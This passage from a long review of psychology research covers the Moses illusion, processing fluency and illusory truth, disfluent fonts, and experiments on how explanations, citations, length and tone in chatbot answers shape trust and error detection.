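Illusory answers fell by only about one in 20 questions, and the effect was statistically reliable in the first experiment but not in the second. Across sound and faulty questions together, the rewards did not increase the number of correct answers. Students mostly became more willing to skip a question, which is sensible when mistakes cost money. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that a lack of effort plays only a minor part in the illusion. Twelve euros is a modest stake compared with a medical decision or a lawsuit, so higher stakes might have a larger effect. Still, even with a reward, a warning and a "can't answer" option on every question, the students accepted almost two errors in five.

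Attempts to make readers more careful helped them catch more errors, but consistently did so partly by making them doubt more of what was correct. The question about the Red Sea was an exception. It helped participants distinguish errors from correct information without making them significantly more suspicious. Song and Schwarz also weakened the illusion by making the questions harder to read.

### Knowledge neglect

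The Moses illusion is a case of knowledge neglect, or failing to use what one knows, which also happens outside trick questions. A Harry Potter fan may answer a question about the villain in "Stephen King's Harry Potter series" without pointing out that J. K. Rowling wrote the books. Marsh and Umanath (2014) suggest that this happens partly because people generally assume that what they read is true, as it usually is, and partly because they are busy following the text. Keeping track of the characters and events in a story leaves readers little attention for comparing each detail with what they know. Expertise reduces the Moses illusion, as Speckmann and Unkelbach note, but even experts have to use their knowledge for it to help.

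Knowledge can also fail to protect people who are judging directly whether a statement is true. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh had people read a list of statements, some of them false, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Participants then rated how true these and other statements were, and a separate test established what they knew. They rated false statements as truer if they had read them before, even when they knew the right answer, in this case a kilt. Unlike the wrong word in the Moses illusion, which is slipped into a question about something else, the false claim here was in plain view. The higher average ratings show that knowing a fact did not fully cancel the effect of having read a claim that contradicted it, though they do not show that people came to believe Scots wear saris.

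Reading an error can also interfere with what a person later remembers. After one of their experiments, Kamas and colleagues asked participants directly who had taken the animals on the Ark, along with similar questions about the other facts. Those who had earlier read the version with the wrong name gave that name 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for those who had read the right name and 3.3% for those whose question had mentioned neither. For the half of the questions that fooled people most often, they gave the wrong name in 21.5% of answers, compared with about 5% in the other two conditions. The test came only minutes later, and Kamas and colleagues expect the effect to fade. Until it does, a reader who rechecks a text against her memory may be relying on the error she read.

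### How far the comparison with generated text goes

Because language models predict likely words, their wrong names, dates and drugs are often closely related to the right ones. Suppose a summary of a hospital case says that a patient received warfarin when the drug was actually heparin. Both drugs prevent blood clots, and neither would be surprising in such a case. If partial matching is right, a doctor who knows the case could accept "warfarin" for much the same reason that people accept "Moses", but she would notice "penicillin". The theory therefore predicts that a model's plausible errors will be harder to notice than its absurd ones, even for readers who know the facts.

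The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to chatbots. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's studies, half the questions contained an error, and the instructions warned participants about the errors. Chatbot users meet errors much less often and usually have no warning as they read, which should make them less alert. But most participants in these experiments were trying to answer trivia questions, which draws attention away from the wording. Büttner also found that people rate the sentences in these experiments as noticeably different from ordinary writing. Most of the experiments use single sentences, though others have found the same effect of similarity in short passages, when a later phrase refers back to the wrong thing.

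The materials also consist largely of names and other nouns. It is easy to say what Moses and Noah have in common, but less clear what makes 1713 similar to 1715. The two years may look alike because they share three digits or belong to the same period. Alternatively, many readers may not remember the exact year, so they have nothing to compare either date with.

The most important limit of illusion studies is that they test facts people know, and researchers take care to exclude the rest. Many errors in generated text concern things the reader has never known. Kara Swisher could tell that the passage in Rosenbaum's book was not hers, but his editors had no memory of her actual words to compare it with, so they were not neglecting something they knew. Reading the sentence more carefully would not have helped them. They could only look up the source or judge the quotation by how it read.

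## Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Someone who has never heard of Osorno can't check the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" against memory. She can still notice how easily the sentence reads, and psychologists have found that this ease, called processing fluency, can make a statement seem truer.

Reading or listening can feel easy for reasons that have no bearing on whether a statement is true. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between print and background, the font, legible handwriting, a clear recording and a familiar accent. But familiar material is also easier to process than new material, as Schwarz points out, so people have some reason to treat ease as a sign that they have met something before. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe how familiarity could then lead to belief.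 A reader who finds a claim familiar may infer that she has probably heard it before, that many other people probably believe it, and that there may therefore be something to it. A legible font can prompt the same inference, although it has nothing to do with how many people believe the claim.

### Colour, rhyme and repetition

Researchers can isolate the effect of reading ease by changing how a statement looks while keeping its words the same. Reber and Schwarz (1999) did this with coloured type in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements that placed a city in a country, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red type were easy to read against the white background, while green, yellow and light blue were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and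 the easy-to-read ones true more often than that.

Wording can have a similar effect. Song and Schwarz cite an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in which people were more likely to accept a rhyming saying, such as "woes unite foes", than an unrhymed version with the same meaning, such as "woes unite enemies". Rhyme is closer than coloured type to a language model's smooth prose, though it may also persuade people because it sounds like a proverb.

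Most of the research concerns repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977 that people rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, distinguish two ways of measuring this effect. One compares a statement's first and second ratings, and the other compares repeated statements with new ones. If people rate a trivia statement 3.4 out of 6 on average, and a week later rate it 3.8 and new statements 3.5, the effect is 0.4 by the first measure and 0.3 by the second.

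Across 70 studies, the repetition effect averaged 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 69% of new ones, where 50% would mean no effect. The colour effect in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55%.

Such averages may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Partly for this reason, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) gathered 182 studies of repetition, with 31,184 participants in total, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Still, researchers have reproduced the repetition effect many times with different kinds of statements, and Fazio and her colleagues found it even for false statements that contradicted what people knew.

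The colour effect has not held up as well. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two attempts to reproduce a 2008 finding by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke that a change in colour contrast from one statement to the next affects how true the next one seems. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading. But they rated those statements no truer, even when an easy statement unexpectedly followed several difficult ones. When the researchers combined their results with earlier studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

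The larger effect of repetition may not come from ease alone, since people may also remember having heard a claim. Repetition also makes more difference when people judge a mixture of repeated and new claims than when every claim is repeated, which suggests that they respond partly to the contrast. A chatbot's answer is usually polished throughout and offers little such contrast, so any effect of its smoothness may depend on what else the user has been reading.

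### The dispute over hard-to-read fonts

If people accept easy text too readily, difficult text might make them more careful. Song and Schwarz tested this with the Moses illusion. They gave 32 students two questions, printed either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, which looks like handwriting. One was the question about Moses and the Ark. The other, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer.

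In the difficult font, the share of students who answered "two" to the Moses question fell from 88% to 53%. But the share who correctly answered "Switzerland" to the other question fell by the same amount. Song and Schwarz concluded that the difficult font made students less willing to rely on the first answer that came to mind, whether it was right or wrong. If the font had only made them pay more attention, they should not have done worse on the Switzerland question.

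In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, although the man swallowed was Jonah. The difficult font again reduced the illusion. Correct answers about Switzerland fell from 63% to 50%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

These experiments were small. The first had only 15 students in the difficult-font group, so one student's answer could change that group's result by almost seven percentage points. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston and found almost no difference between the fonts.

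| Experiment | Participants | Warned about faulty questions | Illusory answers, easy font | Illusory answers, difficult font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |

Meyer and colleagues gave no warning of an error, so a difficult font might still help people who already suspect one. But most people read a chatbot's answer without looking for a particular error, so the Boston survey is closer to their situation.

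The paper mainly concerns a more famous claim about fonts. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. Students who read the puzzles in small, pale italics solved an average of 2.45, while those who read them in a normal font solved 1.90. Several bestselling books repeated the finding.

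Meyer and colleagues combined this experiment with 16 attempts to reproduce it, for a total of 7,367 participants. On average, people solved 1.43 puzzles in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. The hard-to-read font did not help people with high scores on an intelligence test either, and it made no difference whether people read on paper or on a screen.

The original result came entirely from the widget puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font but only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The students who read the normal font had therefore done unusually badly, probably by chance. If half of them had solved the puzzle, the original experiment would not have found a statistically reliable effect.

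In the four experiments that measured time, people took slightly longer with the difficult font, 53 seconds instead of 50, but their answers were no better. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers. Meyer and colleagues thought there was better evidence that difficult fonts help people remember what they read. But *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* (Taylor, Sanson and colleagues) found no such benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to aid memory.

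Of these effects, only the effect of repetition on truth ratings is well supported. Colour contrast has at most a small effect, and difficult fonts do not seem to improve reasoning. The largest experiment suggests that they don't weaken the Moses illusion either, though this is less certain.

### When the cue stops working

In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), the psychologist Christian Unkelbach proposes that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth, because true statements tend to be easier to process. For example, people hear that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they hear that Lyon is, so the true statement is more familiar. On this view, relying on ease is sensible as long as true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones.

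If people learn from experience to associate ease with truth, different experience should teach them a different association. Unkelbach tested this by first showing participants statements that reversed the usual relation between ease and truth. Afterwards, participants treated ease as a sign that a statement was false, which reversed the truth effect. In another experiment, participants learned the reversed association from colour contrast and then applied it to statements that were easy to read because they had seen them before.

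In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that the association between fluency and truth was harder to reverse when they taught the new rule through repetition instead of colour contrast. This may be because people have a lifetime's experience of repeated statements being true but have rarely judged statements by the colour of their type.

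Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such a cue is worth. Suppose half of the sources on some subject are reliable. Of the reliable sources, 80% write polished prose, but only 20% of the unreliable ones do. The probability that a polished source is reliable is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Polish has raised the probability from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that everyone gets access to a language model, and 95% of both reliable and unreliable sources write polished prose:

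(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 50%

Polish no longer helps the reader judge whether a source is reliable. If she still gives a polished source an 80% chance of being reliable, her estimate is 30 percentage points too high. Clumsy writing also stops being a useful warning, because an unpolished source has a 20% chance of being reliable in the first case but a 50% chance in the second.

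Polished prose can gradually become a weaker sign of reliability. Its strength as a sign depends on how much more often reliable sources write well than unreliable ones do. If 95% of reliable sources and 60% of unreliable ones wrote polished prose, polish would still raise the probability that a source is reliable from 50% to 61%.

The same calculation applies to a single chatbot's answers. If the wrong answers are as polished as the right ones, even a well-calibrated user cannot use polish to tell them apart.

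*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "fluency trap" for the habit of trusting fluent text as if it still took effort to produce. In its experiment, users gave fluent hallucinations an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference was not statistically reliable. This does not prove that users found the two equally convincing, but the scores show no sign that they favoured the true text.

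Unkelbach's experiments suggest that readers could learn to stop treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. To do so, they would have to find out which easy statements were false. But when they miss a fluent error, they count it as true, so their experience may reinforce the habit.

### What readers infer about the writer

The feeling that a text is easy to read is different from an inference about its writer. Suppose a landlord receives two letters from prospective tenants. One is in faint grey type, which makes it hard to read but gives him no reason to think less of its writer. The other is easy to read but full of spelling mistakes, so he may conclude that its writer is careless and wonder whether she stated her income correctly. He can make this inference deliberately and give reasons for it, which he could not easily do for a vague feeling that a statement sounds true.

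In experiments, people judged witnesses' competence by how confident they seemed. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) cites a mock trial in which jurors considered the more confident witnesses both more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, people were more likely to believe a highly confident eyewitness than a cautious one who described the same accident. They began to discount unjustified confidence only with experience.

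*Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. A label does not change a headline's wording or make it harder to read, so the lower ratings probably came from what people assumed about how the headlines were produced.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revised scientific abstracts written by either a person or a model. Those who revised a model's abstract were more confident in their edits, and most of this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for how readable the editors found the text. This is some evidence that ease of reading itself raises confidence. However, the researchers did not vary readability independently, so confidence may instead have led people to rate the text as more readable.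 When nobody knew the source of the original abstracts, reviewers were about equally likely to accept the revised versions of both kinds.

When readers trust ordinary writing, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to how easy the text is to read or to what they infer about the writer. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems repeatedly rewrote two scientific texts, one cautious and one assertive. Readers found the final versions of both more credible and trustworthy than the originals, which could be due to either the smoother prose or a more authoritative manner. But the rewriting did not increase readers' intention to use artificial sweeteners.

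### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility takes the place of judging whether something is true, so that people feel they know something without having done the work of finding out. While a search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, a chatbot combines its sources into one answer, which may show no trace of any disagreement between them.

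Quattrociocchi and colleagues think epistemia can occur even when the answer is correct, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. One could object that encyclopaedia readers skip it too. They could reply that the encyclopaedia's editors have evaluated the entry, whereas a language model, as they see it, has no beliefs to check or revise. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that models must always produce an answer, since some newer models often abstain. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as merely more generated text, but it can still warn the reader.

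The essay bases its description of readers on the older psychology of ease and confidence, and reports no new experiment on people who read AI answers. The term comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of models. In an earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment*, three models classified 2,302 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from their homepages. Their classifications matched those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, for between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets.

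Two of the models did almost as well when they received only an outlet's web address. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, Gemini's score fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models probably relied partly on associations from their training text instead of assessing the page itself. This is relevant to whether to let a model judge the news, but it does not show how people react to a model's answers.

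For the published version, Loru and colleagues also recruited non-experts, who followed the same procedure as the models, choosing criteria, looking up content and justifying their ratings. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated news sources. He writes that the people considered outside facts, past events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* describes the human criteria differently, as rhetorical, stylistic and emotional.

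If people judge news by its style, a chatbot's polished prose may also mislead them. But the participants rated news outlets, not chatbot answers, so the comparison could not show whether they mistake a fluent answer for knowledge.

The meaning of "epistemia" also varies. The 2025 essay describes it as a consequence of how generative systems work, not a psychological quirk, but in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". Studies of models can support a claim about how the systems work, but a claim about how people interpret them requires experiments on readers. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning that text can have the form of knowledge without the usual justification, but rejects the comparison between human and machine judgement as the basis for that warning.

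The experiments on colour and rhyme changed how statements were presented and left their meaning largely the same. They found that people sometimes rate a statement as somewhat truer when it is easier to read, but they do not show that plausible wording makes people stop evaluating what they read. A direct test would similarly keep the claims the same but vary how plausible the wording is, then measure both how much people believe the claims and whether they check them.

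## Explanations, length, sources and tone in AI answers

If someone asks a chatbot whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, it usually adds population figures to its "no", and perhaps links, a bulleted list or a friendly opening. All of these can act as surface cues.

Researchers have studied whether explanations, length, sources and tone affect which of two answers people prefer, how much they trust and rely on an answer, and whether they detect its errors. These outcomes can diverge. For example, a student may prefer the longer of two answers because it is more interesting but still not believe it.

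### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 out of 7) as in the right ones (5.97).

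Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

In a study of 16 people, participants said that explanations made them more willing to rely on an answer and that contradictions made them less willing. One ChatGPT reply, for example, claimed both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice. Sources also helped: in 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these the participant had checked sources. The study can suggest which features matter, but it is too small to show how much each one matters.

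To measure the effects, Kim and colleagues registered an analysis plan in advance and ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI system called Theta also answered each question. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The explanations for right and wrong answers read alike because ChatGPT had written them from the same kind of prompt.

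The outcome was reliance, measured by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and the wrong answer was often more plausible. The effect of each feature is therefore the difference between figures down a column, not across a row.

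When Theta gave no sources, explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer. Explained answers scored 5.52 out of 7 when right and 5.51 when wrong, while bare answers scored below 3.

Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question with links and 0.89 minutes without them. Forty-five participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its sources contradicted its answer. But links also raised participants' ratings of how well justified the unexplained wrong answers were, from 2.81 to 3.90. Participants relied on these answers less despite the higher ratings, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

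Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they opened a link, 24.2% where they ignored the links, and 19.5% where there were none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or doubtful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

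Whether adding an explanation to sources helps depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, where half the answers were wrong, participants got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right nine times in ten, they would get 69.2% right with sources alone and 74.2% with both, because explanations persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong, and most of the answers would be right. They would do even better, at 90%, by agreeing with every answer. However, people may well behave differently with a more accurate system.

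Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Still, participants usually accepted the self-contradictory answers, even though they could have rejected them using the explanation alone. This resembles the shallow reading in the experiments on semantic illusions, although some participants may have noticed the contradiction and trusted Theta anyway.

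### Citations that readers do not check

A citation could raise trust even if it is unrelated to the answer. To test this, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it.

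Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Participants hovered over a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and they may have seen only its web address.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that citations in general do. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and random ones lost 0.27 of that, so answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. They did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Their only direct comparison was limited to answers whose random citations participants had checked. These answers averaged 7.55, which was not reliably different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

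Participants who never checked the citations could not tell random ones from relevant ones, so it is also unclear why random citations would lower trust at all. Few answers were checked, so participants who noticed the mismatch would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points to produce the whole effect. But checked answers with random citations were rated, on average, only about half a point lower than cited answers in general. Much of the apparent drop in trust may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

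Citations raised stated trust by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, although participants seldom looked at them. This result is better supported than the finding that participants who checked the citations gave lower ratings. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

### Length, formatting and tone

Most evidence on length and formatting concerns which answers people prefer. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions that differed in length and errors, and edited by hand the answers that did not follow instructions. A total of 377 crowdworkers compared pairs of versions, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

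Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A version rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
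| Grammatical errors only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Based on their ratings, crowdworkers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time, whereas experts would choose the short correct one about 69% of the time. When both answers were correct, both groups preferred the longer one, which is reasonable if it contained more useful detail.

The factual errors were often obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. Many crowdworkers probably read carelessly, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. So the result is better evidence about inattentive raters than about errors that are hard to spot.

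The public votes on Chatbot Arena provide far more data from ordinary users. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site tried to separate the effect of style from each model's underlying strength. Their statistical model can be written as

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style advantage of A))

The style advantage combines differences in length, headers, bold type and lists, each multiplied by a coefficient estimated from the votes. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalised length scale would have about a 56% chance of winning. A one-unit advantage in lists, which had a coefficient of 0.031, would give an answer only about a 51% chance. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent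 appeal of lists therefore came from their use in longer answers.

Adjusting the rankings for style lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In 2025, LMArena (now called Arena) added tone and emoji to the analysis. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, almost the same as before. Another language model classified the tone of the answers. According to the site, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

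These analyses compare votes that users had already cast and do not hold correctness fixed. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may win partly because they are better. If so, adjusting for length also removes credit for some real quality. Cheerfulness may likewise be part of what a user wants from a joke or a birthday message. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for length and formatting, as well as loading time. Both rankings measure which answers people like, not whether they notice errors. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with authoritative and cautious texts comes closer to measuring whether people notice them.

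### Programmers who preferred human answers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, measured whether people noticed errors in ChatGPT's answers and whether they preferred those answers. The researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and judged 77% to be wordy. These figures are for a model that is now several generations old.

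Twelve people with programming experience, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers had chosen eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and formatted both kinds of answer the same way. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and completed about five questions on average.

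Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time. When asked why, seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and failing to notice errors, but the group was so small that this is weak evidence.

Yet participants preferred the human answers 65.18% of the time. They rated them more correct (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's), more concise and more useful, but about equally comprehensive. Good presentation evidently did not outweigh everything else, at least when participants could compare ChatGPT's answer with a better one and had time to test both. They may also have marked ChatGPT's answers down because a machine wrote them, since they correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's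 about 81% of the time.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27% were incorrect. This is weaker evidence of a preference for polished errors than it may seem, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, and choosing at random would have given a figure of about 63%. The study also did not include plainly written versions of the same wrong answers, so it cannot show whether participants would have caught more errors without the clear explanations, which they blamed for the errors they missed.

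## How many errors readers miss, and which kinds

The programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones missed 39% of the incorrect answers. That figure alone does not show how well they could tell wrong answers from right ones, because it does not include how often they judged right answers to be wrong.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. The theory combines the detection rate (or "hit rate") and the false-alarm rate into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

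d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A reader who flags errors and correct statements equally often therefore has a d′ of 0, however many she flags. The four readers in this table are invented.

| Reader | Errors flagged | Correct statements flagged | d′ |
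|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Ben | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| Carla | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Dev | 50% | 2% | 2 |

Detection rate alone doesn't measure how well readers can tell errors from correct statements. Anna and Ben have the highest rates, but Anna is guessing, and Ben is more suspicious than Carla without being any better at telling the two apart.

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, report both rates. They showed 38 students four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a short justification from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. The students rejected the wrong answers in 70 of 76 cases (92.1%) and the right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%), so

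d′ = z(0.921) − z(0.211) = 1.41 + 0.80 ≈ 2.2

Deutsch and Oca conclude that students do not reliably detect wrong solutions, but in their data the students distinguished right solutions from wrong ones rather well and mostly erred by doubting correct ones. Conditions favoured the students, who had all taken or were taking a relevant course and could work out each answer for themselves. The study also used only two wrong solutions, too few to represent all the mistakes GPT-5.1 makes in physics.

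In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking a language model's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Their detection rate was less than half the students', partly because the experts objected less readily. With the same d′ and the students' false-alarm rate, the experts would have caught about 63%.

### Learners with a textbook at hand

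In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues tested error detection in a setting closer to ordinary study, where people seldom stop to mark each chatbot answer right or wrong. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was working on. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook or the web as they saw fit. They could report a problem with a button under every response, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

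According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Missed errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% could understate how many errors they noticed. But if most had noticed and looked up the right answer, their practice scores should not have fallen so far. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though it would be hard to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points by those differences alone. Stevens News gives no false-alarm rate, so we cannot calculate d′ or tell how much of the low reporting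 rate came from failure to recognise errors and how much from reluctance to report them.

Some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This strategy doesn't work for beginners, who may know nothing about the point or be wrong about it. Other participants assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often.

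People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while the errors lowered practice scores more among women and people who knew less about statistics. It is unclear whether experience with AI helps in general, because Deutsch and Oca found that engineering students who used AI often judged fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). However, each student answered only four questions, and weaker students may simply use AI more.

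### Small and large distortions

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) varied how far an answer departed from the truth. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had ChatGPT write three answers to each: one correct, one with subtle fabrications (a "minor hallucination") and one with conspicuous fabrications (a "major hallucination"). For example, the sun seen from space was white in the correct answer, pale violet in the minor hallucination and neon green in the major one, which added that the world's space agencies kept the colour a closely guarded secret.

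Each of the 419 participants, all U.S. residents, rated the accuracy of six answers of each kind on a five-point scale. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Kind of answer | Judged inaccurate, no warning | Judged inaccurate, warning | d′, no warning | d′, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 8% | | |
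| Minor hallucination | 25% | 32% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Major hallucination | 48% | 57% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

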